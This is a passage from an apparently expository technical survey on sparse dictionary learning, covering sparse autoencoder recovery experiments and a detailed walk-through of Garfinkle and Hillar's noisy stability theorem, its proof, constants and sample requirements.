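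Measurements of the atoms support this. For 5,000 atoms, the average cosine between learned and true atoms was between 0.2 and 0.35, which corresponds to a distance of more than 1.1. Correcting the atoms' lengths made no difference, so the errors were in their directions. The supports were also wrong. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest encoder outputs, selected about ten atoms as intended, but only 3% of its selections were correct.

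The encoder was still partly responsible for the low scores. The frozen-decoder test used a penalty weight of 0.1. At a better weight of about 0.5, FISTA on a frozen decoder with 5,000 atoms scored about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder and about 0.95 for the true dictionary, so better decoding closed about a fifth of the gap. TopK was an exception on small problems. With 100 atoms, its decoder had an average cosine of 0.93, and its codes scored about 0.87. The paper is inconsistent about whether this advantage holds for larger problems. Its text describes TopK's cosines as poor for 5,000 atoms, but a figure caption puts them above 0.9 at every size.

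Part of the failure at large sizes may come from a lack of data. With 5,000 training samples, ten active atoms per sample and 5,000 atoms, each atom is active in only about ten samples. In a separate experiment with 100 atoms, DL-FISTA scored about 0.5 with that many samples per atom and 0.98 with ten times as many. The TopK and ReLU autoencoders in that experiment stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples.

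The true dictionary is unknown for real language-model activations, so the same separation is impossible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the codes. For Gemma-2-2B activations, average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8% with DL-FISTA codes, 94.6% with TopK autoencoder codes, and 95.6% with the raw activations.

### When better decoding helps

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the frozen-decoder test with much more data. They generated a million 768-dimensional vectors, each with about 60 active atoms, and trained for five passes. The table compares the encoder's codes with FISTA's for the same decoder, using the same kind of correlation with the true coefficients.

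| Autoencoder | Atoms | Mean cosine to true atoms | Correlation, encoder | Correlation, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
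| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Most of the error that remains with an accurate dictionary comes from the encoder, and FISTA removes much of it, but better decoding helps very little when the dictionary is poor. The results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues mostly involve poor dictionaries. A cosine of 0.983 corresponds to an atom distance of about 0.18, so even the best dictionary in the table is less accurate than the one in the example with 40 atoms. Yet its codes are good, which suggests that the errors in its atoms are not aligned.

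A random vector in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.14 with the closest of 9,216 random atoms, so TopK's 0.227 is not far above chance. This is hard to see from the reconstruction, because with 12,288 atoms the TopK autoencoder still explained 40% of the variance in the data, even though its codes were almost unrelated to the true ones.

Freezing the decoder measures the encoder's error only after training. During training, poor codes lead to poor updates of the atoms, so the encoder may cause some of the dictionary error. Choi and colleagues tested this by computing the codes with FISTA throughout training, and recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings. Their method also refits the coefficients without the penalty and discourages similar atoms from being active together, so the improvement may not be due to FISTA alone.

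### A correct dictionary with the wrong codes

A simple encoder can fail to find the codes even when the decoder is perfect. The earlier three-atom dictionary, with d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), has unique 1-sparse codes, and this example uses all those with one positive coefficient. A ReLU encoder computes max(0, w·x + b) for each atom, with separate weights w and bias b for each. For atom 3 to stay inactive on every positive multiple of d₁ and d₂, both entries of w and the bias must be at most zero. This makes w·x + b at most zero for every positive multiple of d₃ as well, so atom 3 never becomes active on the inputs it should represent. The failure comes from the encoder's form, since keeping only the largest inner product between x and the atoms would recover all these codes correctly.

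*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, analyses the problem more generally. Part of its upper bound on the code error comes from the dictionary's coherence and the number of active atoms. Its lower bound shows that instability in how the encoder and decoder act on the codes also contributes to the error, and that the codes can be wrong even when the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact. The paper therefore adds a training penalty that encourages self-consistent codes, and reports better recovery on synthetic and real data without changing the autoencoder's architecture.

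## How far can noise move a learned dictionary?

Hillar and Sommer proved that enough exactly sparse, noise-free samples determine a dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) extended this theorem to noisy data, showing that any dictionary whose k-sparse codes fit all the samples closely has atoms near the true ones, with an error at most proportional to the misfit. As in the noise-free theorem, the fitted dictionary need not meet the spark condition.

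### The definition of stability

Let Dz_1, …, Dz_N be clean data vectors with k-sparse codes. Garfinkle and Hillar call this representation *stable* if, for all accuracies δ₁ and δ₂ above zero, there is a tolerance ε above zero with the following property. Whenever a dictionary D̂ with m atoms and k-sparse codes ẑ_1, …, ẑ_N satisfy

‖Dz_i − D̂ẑ_i‖ ≤ ε for every sample i,

there are a permutation matrix P and an invertible diagonal matrix Λ such that

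‖d_j − (D̂PΛ)_j‖ ≤ δ₁ and ‖z_i − Λ⁻¹Pᵀẑ_i‖₁ ≤ δ₂

for every atom j and every sample i. P and Λ give the atoms of D̂ the order and scale of those in D, and the same two matrices have to work for the whole dataset.

Here ε bounds the distance between the reconstruction D̂ẑ_i and the unobserved clean data. By the triangle inequality, this bound holds if the noise has length at most ε/2 and D̂ẑ_i is within ε/2 of the noisy data.

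Λ may rescale an atom by any factor. If both dictionaries have unit-length atoms and Λ may only flip signs, the atom error grows by a factor of at most √2.

### Supports that single out each atom

Some datasets cannot determine the dictionary, however many samples they contain. Suppose every sample that uses atom d_i also uses atom d_j. If we replace d_i with d_i + d_j and subtract the coefficient of d_i from that of d_j in each sample, the new dictionary fits every sample exactly and needs no more active atoms than the old one. To rule this out, the samples that use any given atom must have no other atom in common.

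Garfinkle and Hillar call this the *singleton intersection property*. Their theorem requires the data to cover a *support design*, which is a collection of supports that has this property and in which every atom belongs to the same number of supports, r. The set of all C(m,k) supports is one example, but much smaller designs exist. If the atoms are arranged in a circle, the m runs of k consecutive atoms form a design with r = k. If m = k², the atoms can be arranged in a square grid, whose rows and columns form a design with r = 2.

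For nine atoms and k = 3, these three designs have 84, 9 and 6 supports. The grid is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

and atom 5 is the only one that the row {4, 5, 6} and the column {2, 5, 8} share. No design for these sizes can be smaller, because for k > 1 every atom has to belong to at least two supports, so there must be at least 2m/k supports. Garfinkle (2020), in *A Tale of Two Dictionary Learning Problems*, poses the smallest design for general m and k as an open question.

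Small designs make the theorem more realistic. Garfinkle and Hillar write that all earlier results they knew of required the data to contain every combination of k atoms, which real datasets almost never do.

### The main theorem

Besides a support design, the theorem needs conditions on the dictionary and the codes. The atoms in the union of any two supports from the design must be linearly independent, so that D cannot shrink a code supported on such a union by more than a fixed factor. Each support in the design must have more than (k − 1)·C(m,k) codes, and any k codes on the same support must be linearly independent. Otherwise the samples might span only part of the subspace that the k atoms span.

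Let L_s = σ_s/√s, where σ_s is the smallest singular value over s-sparse supports. If ε < L_2/C₁, every dictionary D̂ of m atoms with k-sparse codes satisfying the inequality above also satisfies, for suitable P and Λ,

‖d_j − (D̂PΛ)_j‖ ≤ C₁ε for every atom j.

The constant C₁ depends on the true dictionary, the support design and the true codes, but not on D̂. Garfinkle and Hillar note that an error proportional to ε is essentially the best possible.

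The codes are stable too if D meets the spark condition and ε < L_2k/C₁. They then satisfy

‖z_i − Λ⁻¹Pᵀẑ_i‖₁ ≤ (1 + C₁‖z_i‖₁)ε/(L_2k − C₁ε).

The bound follows from the earlier argument for a slightly wrong dictionary, with an atom error of C₁ε. That error adds at most C₁ε‖z_i‖₁ to the misfit and lowers L_2k by at most C₁ε. Dividing by L_2k instead of σ_2k bounds the sum of the absolute errors rather than their Euclidean length. Since L_2k stays positive, D̂ also satisfies the spark condition, so this does not have to be assumed.

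For example, if k = 8, σ_16 = 0.8, C₁ = 10, ε = 0.001 and the code has ‖z‖₁ = 5, then L_16 = 0.2, each atom is accurate to within 0.01, and the code error is at most 0.051/0.19 ≈ 0.27. The error in the atoms contributes 0.050 of the 0.051, and the misfit contributes 0.001. With unit-length atoms, L_2k is at most 1/√(2k), so the more atoms are active, the more accurate the dictionary has to be before the theorem guarantees anything about the codes.

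### Why the noise has to be below a threshold

For unit-length atoms, L_2 equals √((1 − μ)/2), which is the distance from either of the two closest atoms to the line halfway between them (after a sign flip, if necessary). The condition C₁ε < L_2 therefore prevents a single atom of D̂ from matching two true atoms.

A counterexample in the paper shows what can happen at the threshold. Let D be the identity matrix and let the samples be its atoms e_1, …, e_m, so that k = 1, C₁ = 1 and L_2 = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Take D̂ to have the columns

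0, (e_1 + e_2)/2, e_3, …, e_m.

The second column of D̂ approximates both e_1 and e_2 with an error of 0.707, and the remaining samples fit exactly, so D̂ meets the fitting requirement at ε = 0.707. But one true atom has no counterpart in D̂, and pairing it with the zero column gives an error of 1, more than the permitted 0.707.

Garfinkle and Hillar conclude that the condition on ε is necessary, but the example proves this only for k = 1. For larger k, C₁ comes from a chain of inequalities that may be loose, so the dictionary may well remain stable above the threshold.

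### The proof for one active atom

When k = 1, a single sample c_i·d_i per atom is enough if every c_i is nonzero. Here C₁ = 1/c, where c is the smallest |c_i|, so the theorem assumes ε < c·L_2.

The code ẑ_i has at most one active atom. Call its index π(i) and its coefficient ĉ_i, so that

‖c_i d_i − ĉ_i d̂_π(i)‖ ≤ ε.

The coefficient ĉ_i cannot be zero. If it were, c_i d_i would have length at most ε, so |c_i| ≤ ε < c·L_2. Since L_2 is less than 1 for unit-length atoms, |c_i| would then be smaller than c.

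Nor can two samples use the same atom of D̂. Suppose samples i and j both use d̂_ℓ. Multiply the difference c_j d_j − ĉ_j d̂_ℓ by ĉ_i, multiply c_i d_i − ĉ_i d̂_ℓ by ĉ_j, and subtract. The atom d̂_ℓ cancels, which leaves

‖ĉ_i c_j d_j − ĉ_j c_i d_i‖ ≤ (|ĉ_i| + |ĉ_j|)ε.

The vector on the left is the image of a 2-sparse code, so its length is at least L_2 times the sum of the absolute values of the code's coefficients, and so at least L_2·c·(|ĉ_i| + |ĉ_j|). Together the two inequalities give ε ≥ c·L_2, which contradicts the assumption.

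The m true atoms therefore correspond to m different atoms of D̂. Dividing the first inequality by |c_i| gives

‖d_i − (ĉ_i/c_i)d̂_π(i)‖ ≤ ε/|c_i| ≤ C₁ε,

which completes the proof. The middle expression is a separate bound for each atom. An atom whose sample has coefficient 10 is ten times as accurate, according to this bound, as one whose sample has coefficient 1.

### From samples to subspaces

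For larger k, no sample isolates a single atom. The proof therefore compares subspaces and recovers the atoms from their intersections.

Each support S in the design has more than (k − 1)·C(m,k) samples, and D̂ has C(m,k) possible supports of size k. By the *pigeonhole principle*, at least k samples from S must share a support Ŝ in D̂, however D̂ assigns its codes. In the grid example, D̂ has 84 supports of size 3, and each row or column has 169 samples. Since 169 is more than 2 · 84 = 168, at least three samples from the same row or column must share a support in D̂.

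These k clean samples form a basis of the subspace that the atoms in S span. Any vector y in that subspace is a combination of them with some weights w_i. The same combination of the reconstructions D̂ẑ_i lies in the span of Ŝ, and it differs from y by at most

ε Σ|w_i| ≤ ε√k‖w‖ ≤ (ε√k/σ)‖y‖,

where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the k samples. Every unit vector in the true subspace is therefore within ε√k/σ of the other subspace. If the samples are nearly parallel, σ is small, and a slight error in them can tilt the subspace a lot. For orthonormal d₁ and d₂, the samples d₁ + d₂ and d₁ limit the tilt to 2.3ε, whereas d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + 1.1d₂ limit it only to 29ε.

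### From subspaces to atoms

In the grid, the span of row {4, 5, 6} and the span of column {2, 5, 8} intersect in the line through d₅ because the atoms in the union of the two supports are linearly independent. The subspaces of D̂ are only close to the true ones, so the proof must show that their intersections are also close to the true intersections.

A vector can be close to each of two subspaces but far from their intersection. If two planes in three dimensions meet at an angle of 10 degrees, a unit vector halfway between them and perpendicular to their common line is 0.087 from each plane but 1 from the line. Any bound on the distance to the intersection therefore has to depend on the angles between the subspaces.

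Garfinkle and Hillar get such a bound from the method of alternating projections, which starts from a vector u and repeatedly projects it onto each subspace in turn. The result converges to the nearest point in the intersection. One round moves u by at most the sum of its distances to the subspaces. The distance that remains is at most ξ times the original distance to the intersection, where ξ < 1 depends on the angles. The original distance is at most the sum of these two amounts, so

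distance to the intersection ≤ (sum of the distances to the subspaces)/(1 − ξ).

We still have to show that the matched supports in D̂ overlap in the same pattern as the true ones. In the grid, no three of the six rows and columns share an atom, so the spans of any three have only the zero vector in common. If three matched supports shared an atom of D̂, that atom, scaled to length one, would lie less than 1 away from the zero vector, which is impossible. So each atom of D̂ belongs to at most two matched supports. The six matched supports have 18 places in total and D̂ has nine atoms, so each atom belongs to exactly two.

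If an atom of D̂ belongs to two matched supports, it lies close to the intersection of the two corresponding true subspaces. This intersection cannot be {0}, so the true supports are a row and a column, which share exactly one atom. Two atoms of D̂ cannot correspond to the same true atom, because the plane they span would then lie close to a line. The matching is therefore one-to-one, and the last step of the k = 1 proof turns closeness of lines into closeness of atoms. C₁ combines the error amplification from samples to subspaces and from subspaces to atoms.

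Garfinkle explains that the counting argument replaces an induction in Hillar and Sommer's noise-free proof, and that the induction works only if the data cover all supports.

### Almost all dictionaries are stable

The theorem's conditions on the dictionary and codes fail only in exceptional cases. If n ≥ min(2k, m), a dictionary violates the spark condition only if a certain polynomial in its entries is zero, and the dictionaries for which this happens have volume zero in the space of all dictionaries. Garfinkle and Hillar extend this to the whole dataset. If the dictionary's entries and the nonzero coefficients are drawn independently from continuous distributions, and each support in a design has enough codes, the representation is stable with probability one.

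This guarantees only that some positive tolerance ε exists. Near an exceptional dictionary, the tolerance can be arbitrarily small.

### Minimising the total number of active coefficients

The main theorem assumes that every code of D̂ has at most k active atoms. In practice k is often unknown, so people look instead for the dictionary that uses the fewest active coefficients over the whole dataset, with a misfit of at most ε/2 on each sample. Garfinkle and Hillar's Theorem 2 gives the same bounds for every solution to this problem, but it requires more samples per support (1,465 instead of 169 for the 3 × 3 grid).

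The proof shows that almost all the optimal codes are k-sparse anyway. The true codes fit the data and have at most kN active coefficients in total, so the optimal codes have no more than that. Every code with more than k active atoms must therefore be offset by codes with fewer. Since a code can fall below k by at most k coefficients, there are at most k times as many codes with more than k active atoms as with fewer.

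Few samples have codes in D̂ with fewer than k nonzero entries. If too many samples shared a support of fewer than k atoms in D̂, then k of them would come from the same true support. Their k-dimensional subspace would then have to be close to a subspace of lower dimension, which is impossible. Once each true support has enough samples, more than (k − 1)·C(m,k) of them have k-sparse codes in D̂, and the main theorem applies.

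### A dictionary with too many atoms

The true number of atoms is usually unknown as well. Suppose D̂ has m̂ atoms, with m̂ in place of m in the sample requirement. If ε is below the threshold, m̂ cannot be smaller than m. If m̂ is larger than m, at least

m − (r − 1)(m̂ − m)

true atoms still have a partner in D̂ within C₁ε, as long as this number is positive. Some limit on m̂ is unavoidable, because a dictionary with N atoms could simply contain every sample.

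For the 3 × 3 grid, a dictionary of 10 atoms must contain at least eight of the nine true atoms, and a dictionary of 12 must contain at least six. With 18 atoms, none of the true atoms are guaranteed. The guaranteed number falls faster for designs with larger r. With m = 100 and k = 10, a dictionary of 105 atoms must contain at least 95 true atoms if the data cover a grid, but only 55 if they cover the runs of ten neighbours on a circle.

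The count for the grid is exact. If the data use only the six rows and columns, two atoms, d₄ + d₅ and d₂ + d₅, can replace d₅. Samples from row {4, 5, 6} then use d₄ + d₅, and those from column {2, 5, 8} use d₂ + d₅. All the codes remain 3-sparse and fit the data exactly, but d₅ is no longer in the dictionary. A few samples with a support such as {1, 5, 9} could rule out this replacement.

When m̂ > m, Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee covers the dictionary but not the codes. They also state the code bound for the coefficients of the recovered atoms in this case, but their proof of this bound treats only m̂ = m, and the claim is false in general. Let D be the identity matrix and let D̂ contain the same atoms plus e_1 + e_2, with k = 2 and the pairs of neighbours on a circle as the design. The sample e_1 + 2e_2 equals (e_1 + e_2) + e_2, so it has a 2-sparse code in D̂ with coefficients 0 on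 e_1 and 1 on e_2, instead of the true 1 and 2. The fit is exact and D̂ contains all the true atoms, so the stated bound would allow no error, yet both coefficients are off by 1.

### Recovery without the spark condition

The theorem needs linear independence only for unions of two supports from the design, so a dictionary can be recoverable even if it violates the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions,

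e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4, e_5 and v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5,

where v is not scaled to length one. For k = 2, the spark condition requires every four atoms to be linearly independent, but atoms 1, 3, 5 and 6 are not.

If the atoms are arranged in a circle and only neighbours are active together, the supports are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5}, {5, 6} and {6, 1}. Each atom is the only common member of its two supports. No union of two supports is {1, 3, 5, 6}, so the atoms in each union are linearly independent, and with enough samples the data determine the dictionary stably.

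They still do not determine the codes. The vector v − e_5 has a code on the support {5, 6}, but it also equals e_1 + e_3. Someone who knows the dictionary exactly but not the permitted supports cannot tell which pair of atoms produced it. The code bound therefore requires the full spark condition again.

### Open questions

Garfinkle and Hillar prove that their conditions on the number of samples, the support design and the tolerable error are sufficient, but leave open which are necessary. The example with d_i + d_j shows that the singleton intersection property is necessary if the design includes every support in the data. The atoms probably do not all need to appear in the same number of supports, since Garfinkle notes that his proof still recovers some atoms from less regular designs. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, derive a necessary lower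 bound on the number of samples, but for dictionaries that are not overcomplete.

The theorem also assumes the worst possible noise. Random noise in many dimensions rarely points in a harmful direction, and Garfinkle and Hillar expect that considerably weaker conditions could suffice for a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

Another open problem is how to check the theorem's conditions efficiently. In principle, one can use the theorem to test a learned dictionary without knowing the true one, by substituting D̂ and its codes for D and z. If they satisfy the conditions, every other dictionary that fits the data equally well, including the true one, must be close to D̂. But the general test includes the spark condition, which is NP-hard to decide, and computing C₁ takes exponential time unless both k and r are fixed. Garfinkle and Hillar ask in which special cases an efficient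 test exists, and whether necessary conditions would be just as hard to check. *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (2021), a survey, describes dictionary learning itself as NP-hard and hard to approximate, with no general-purpose exact method.

For a known dictionary, ℓ1 minimisation avoids the search over supports, so Garfinkle asks whether minimising the sum of all absolute coefficients could also identify an unknown dictionary. He proves that it can for k = 1 without noise, when D̂ has m unit-length atoms and the data contain one multiple of each true atom. A combination of unit vectors is never longer than the sum of its absolute coefficients, so the absolute coefficients in any code for c_i d_i sum to at least |c_i|. The true dictionary attains this minimum for every sample, and another dictionary can do so only if it has an atom parallel to each d_i. He suspects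 that a similar geometric argument works for larger k but has no proof.

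## What makes the constants in the dictionary guarantee large?

The theorem bounds the error in each atom by C₁ε, and it applies only if ε < L_2/C₁. A large C₁ therefore loosens the bound and also shrinks the range of noise it covers. For unit-length atoms, Garfinkle and Hillar define the constant as

C₂ = (r + 1)/(1 − ξ) and C₁ = C₂/L.

C₂ accounts for the loss of accuracy in recovering atoms from subspaces. It depends on r, the number of supports that share an atom, and on ξ, which is close to 1 when the subspaces meet at small angles. Dividing by L accounts for the loss in recovering the subspaces from samples. This makes the constant large when the codes on some support are too similar, because L is then small.

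### Angles between subspaces

To compute ξ for a group of r + 1 supports, put the subspaces they span in some order. Let θ_i be the angle between the i-th subspace and the intersection of all later ones, leaving out any directions the two have in common. Then

ξ² = 1 − sin²θ_1 · sin²θ_2 ⋯ sin²θ_r

for the order that makes the product largest. C₂ uses the largest ξ of any group in the design.

A product of many numbers below 1 can be tiny even if none of them is small. If all r angles have sine s and s^(2r) is small, then 1 − ξ is about s^(2r)/2, and C₂ is about 2(r + 1)/s^(2r). The table gives C₂ for three angles.

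| r | 82 degrees (s = 0.99) | 64 degrees (s = 0.9) | 30 degrees (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 94 |
| 10 | 19 | 175 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 40 | 160 | 4 × 10⁵ | 10²⁶ |

These numbers only illustrate the formula, because many angles in a real design may be right angles. An angle counts as 90 degrees whenever one subspace contains the other. In the circle design, whose supports are the runs of k neighbouring atoms, any k + 1 runs include two with no atom in common, provided m is at least 3k − 2. The subspaces of those two runs intersect only in the zero vector, so if they come last in the order, all the other angles are right angles. With r = 40 and s = 0.9, C₂ is then 41/(1 − 0.436) ≈ 73 instead of 4 × 10⁵. The same argument applies to the grid, since any three of its rows and columns include two rows or two columns.

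The remaining factor, r + 1, is 3 for the grid, 4 for the circle and 29 for the set of all supports when there are nine atoms and k = 3. Data that cover every support need not have the factor of 29, because one can apply the theorem to only the samples whose supports form a grid.

Garfinkle computed C₂ for grids of 16 to 144 atoms, with random dictionaries that had three quarters as many dimensions as atoms. The values became more concentrated as the grids grew, and he conjectures that this holds generally when k grows but k/m shrinks. A standard estimate for random subspaces gives a largest cosine between two rows of about 0.94 for 16 atoms and 0.63 for 144, so C₂ should be roughly 50 for 16 atoms and 8 for 144.

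### How accurate C₂ is

Part of C₂'s size comes from the method of proof. For k = 1, the formula gives C₂ = 2/(1 − μ), which is 20 when μ = 0.9, but the direct proof for that case shows that C₂ = 1 is enough.

The alternating-projection argument also gives a loose bound when angles are small. If a vector lies within ε of two subspaces that meet at angle θ, the argument shows that it lies within 2ε/(1 − cos θ) of their intersection. The best possible bound is ε/sin(θ/2). At 10 degrees, the two bounds are 132ε and 11.5ε.

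For three or more subspaces, the angles between pairs do not determine how fast alternating projections converge. Badea, Grivaux and Müller (2010), in *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections*, therefore define a single cosine c for the whole collection. Using an identity for c from Feshchenko (2019), in *On the optimal error bound for the first step*, one can show that a vector within ε of each of ℓ subspaces lies within

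ε√(ℓ/((ℓ − 1)(1 − c)))

of their intersection. This avoids the factor r + 1, though c may itself approach 1 as the collection grows. In the circle design, two subspaces are enough: the run that ends at an atom and the run that starts there share only that atom. If every relevant angle has sine 0.9, the constant falls from 73 to 1.9.

For some dictionaries, however, the published C₂ is too small. The proof also needs ξ for groups of r supports that share an atom. Garfinkle and Hillar leave these groups out because they assume that adding a subspace to a group never lowers ξ, but it can. In the 3 × 3 grid, suppose atoms 2 and 3 each have inner product 0.499 with atoms 4 and 7, and all other pairs are orthogonal. The formula then gives a C₂ of at most 10.2. But moving atom 1 by 0.1 in the direction of d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₇ tilts the spans of row {1, 2, 3} and column {1, 4, 7} by only about 0.003,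 because both spans nearly contain that direction. The other four spans do not change, so the atom moves more than 30 times as far as any span. Including the groups of r supports in the maximum repairs the proof and raises C₂ to 1,500 in this example.

### Codes that are nearly proportional

L is the smallest singular value of any k samples on the same support, divided by √k. It is small if some k of these samples nearly lie in a subspace of dimension less than k.

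Take three orthonormal atoms and k = 2, with the supports {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 1}. Suppose the codes on {1, 2} all have the form (1, t), with t between 1 and 1.1. The samples on this support then point in almost the same direction, and a different dictionary fits them nearly as well:

d̂₁ = d₁ − 0.21d₃, d̂₂ = d₂ + 0.2d₃, d̂₃ = d₃.

Combining d̂₁ and d̂₂ with coefficients 1 and t gives the true sample plus (0.2t − 0.21)d₃, an error of at most 0.01. Samples on the other two supports still fit exactly, because d̂₂ lies in the plane of d₂ and d₃, and d̂₁ lies in the plane of d₁ and d₃. Two atoms can therefore be off by about 0.2, or 11 degrees, when the misfit is at most 0.01, less than 1% of the samples' length, and more samples of the same kind would not rule this out.

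If the samples on {1, 2} included the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1), a misfit of 0.01 would allow each of these two atoms a component of at most 0.01 along d₃. The error allowed in the atoms depends on how much the ratio of their coefficients varies, so data in which two atoms always appear in similar proportions determine them poorly.

### Why more samples can make C₁ larger

The pigeonhole principle guarantees that some k samples from each true support share a support in D̂, but it doesn't identify which ones. L therefore has to hold for the worst choice of k samples, so adding samples can lower L but never raise it. One can discard nearly parallel samples before applying the theorem, but more than (k − 1)·C(m,k) must remain on each support.

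This requirement alone makes C₁ large. With m = 10 and k = 2, each support needs 46 samples, all in one plane. In any arrangement, the lines through some two of them are at most 3.9 degrees apart. If no sample is longer than 1, L is at most 0.034 and C₁ is at least 29 times C₂. With m = 100 and k still 2, each support needs 4,951 samples, and C₁ is at least 3,150 times C₂. These values are for evenly spaced directions. If the directions are random, the closest two of 46 samples are typically about 46 times closer together.

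Garfinkle reports that a reviewer worried about the typical size of C₁, and replies that L is a standard quantity in compressed sensing, with reasonable values for many random dictionaries and codes. But those results concern groups of atoms in a space with enough dimensions to keep them far from linearly dependent. In the dictionary guarantee, thousands of samples may share a space of only k dimensions, so some k of them are bound to be nearly dependent.

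The codes that Garfinkle and Hillar use to show that suitable data exist have a similar problem. The coefficients of each code are powers of a single number, (γ, γ², …, γᵏ), with a different γ for each sample. Any k such codes are linearly independent, but often only barely. For the closely related codes (1, γ, …, γᵏ⁻¹), *Vandermonde Matrices with Nodes in the Unit Disk and the Large Sieve* (2017) recounts a bound by Beckermann: for any k nonzero real values of γ, the largest singular value exceeds the smallest by a factor of at least

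√2(1 + √2)ᵏ⁻¹/√(k + 1).

This is about 1,200 for k = 10 and 6 million for k = 20. According to *How Bad Are Vandermonde Matrices?* (2015), large matrices of this type avoid exponential growth only if the numbers γ are spaced roughly evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane, which is impossible for real numbers.

### Where the sample count comes from

D̂ could spread (k − 1)·C(m,k) samples over its supports without any k of them sharing one, so the pigeonhole step needs one more than that on each true support. The circle design has m supports, so the total is

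N = m[(k − 1)·C(m,k) + 1] = m(k − 1)·C(m,k) + m.

| Atoms m | Active atoms k | Samples per support | Total N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 16 | 96 |
| 10 | 2 | 46 | 460 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,009 | 10,090 |
| 20 | 5 | 62,017 | 1.2 million |
| 50 | 5 | 8.5 million | 420 million |
| 64 | 8 | 31 billion | 2 × 10¹² |

The last row uses the dimensions of Garfinkle and Hillar's demonstration, which generated noisy data from 8-sparse combinations of 64 cosine patterns. FastICA, a standard algorithm, recovered the patterns with an error that grew with the noise. An 8 × 8 grid reduces the number of supports needed from 64 to 16, but still requires 5 × 10¹¹ samples.

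For fixed k, the number of samples N grows polynomially in m, roughly like mᵏ⁺¹. If k is a fixed fraction of m, N grows exponentially. For m = 10 and k = 2, N is 460. This is far fewer than the 4,050 samples in Hillar and Sommer's noise-free construction but more than their 135 random codes, which have to cover all 45 supports instead of ten.

Garfinkle notes one improvement, though he considers it negligible. Two true supports can never correspond to the same support in D̂, so each match leaves one fewer possibility for the next.

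### Fewer samples with high probability

The sample count is large enough to cover the worst case, in which D̂ spreads the samples over its supports as evenly as possible. If the samples were spread at random, some k of them would share a support with far fewer samples, just as two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Garfinkle and Hillar use this to extend the theorem to any number of samples, though the guarantee then holds with some probability instead of with certainty. They report that in simulations with small designs, this probability quickly approaches one once N exceeds a small fraction of the full count.

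Garfinkle's thesis gives a formula for the chance that this step succeeds in the circle design. The formula is the fraction of ways to divide one support's samples among the supports of D̂ in which at least k samples fall in the same support, raised to the power m because the step must succeed for every true support. For m = 10 and k = 2, the chance is 92% with 15 samples per support and 99.8% with 20, while certainty requires 46.

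The formula treats every list of counts as equally likely, which makes crowding more common than if each sample's support were chosen independently. With independent choices, the chances are 47% and 94%. Both calculations show only how unusual an arrangement has to be for the pigeonhole step to fail. They don't predict how often a learning algorithm succeeds, because algorithms do not choose supports at random.

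### Which constants can be computed

Garfinkle and Hillar stress that C₁ is explicit and computable. Each singular value and angle takes one routine matrix calculation, but the number of cases makes C₁ difficult to compute.

Computing L requires the smallest singular value for every set of k samples on every support. For m = 10 and k = 2, this means 1,035 pairs per support, which takes almost no time. For m = 20 and k = 5, it means about 8 × 10²¹ sets of five samples per support. The running time is polynomial for fixed k, as Garfinkle and Hillar say, but the computation is already far from feasible at this size.

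Coherence is an easy-to-compute substitute in many sparse recovery problems, but it does not help bound L once k is 3 or more. At most six lines in three-dimensional space can all be at least 60 degrees apart. With nine atoms and k = 3, each support has 169 samples, so some pair must be less than 60 degrees apart. The coherence μ of the normalised samples therefore exceeds 1/2, which makes the usual lower bound on the squared singular value, 1 − (k − 1)μ, negative.

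Computing C₂ requires checking every group of r + 1 supports. The circle with m = 20 and k = 5 has 38,760 such groups, each with 720 possible orders. Any order gives a valid bound on ξ, so one can use a convenient order instead of searching for the best. The two-subspace argument for the circle requires checking only the 190 pairs of runs.

The quantities that describe the dictionary alone also differ in how hard they are to compute. L_2 follows directly from coherence. The code guarantee needs L_2k, and even deciding whether L_2k is positive means checking the spark condition, which is NP-hard. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, prove that computing the best restricted isometry constant and the best null space constant is also NP-hard. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) shows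 that checking whether a matrix meets a given restricted isometry constant is NP-hard too. These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out fast methods for dictionaries with special structure.

### Linear growth with an unknown constant

The error bound is proportional to ε, so halving the noise halves the bound. But without knowing C₁, we can't tell whether the theorem covers a given noise level.

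Even in the most favourable case, the theorem allows very little noise. For ten orthonormal atoms with k = 2, the circle design, and samples of length 1 in evenly spaced directions, every relevant angle is a right angle, so C₂ = 3 and C₁ = 3/0.034 ≈ 88. The theorem requires ε < 0.707/88, or about 0.8% of the samples' length. With 100 orthonormal atoms, C₁ is about 9,500 and the limit is 0.0075%. At 1% noise the theorem does not apply in either case, although orthonormal atoms with such varied codes are about as easy to identify as a dictionary can be.

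## Does dictionary learning tolerate random noise, outliers and decaying coefficients?

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem covers every dictionary that fits the data, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the noise. Other results assume random codes and random noise, and their conclusions are weaker. Some show only that a cost function has a local optimum near the true dictionary D, and others show only that a particular algorithm reaches D when it starts nearby.

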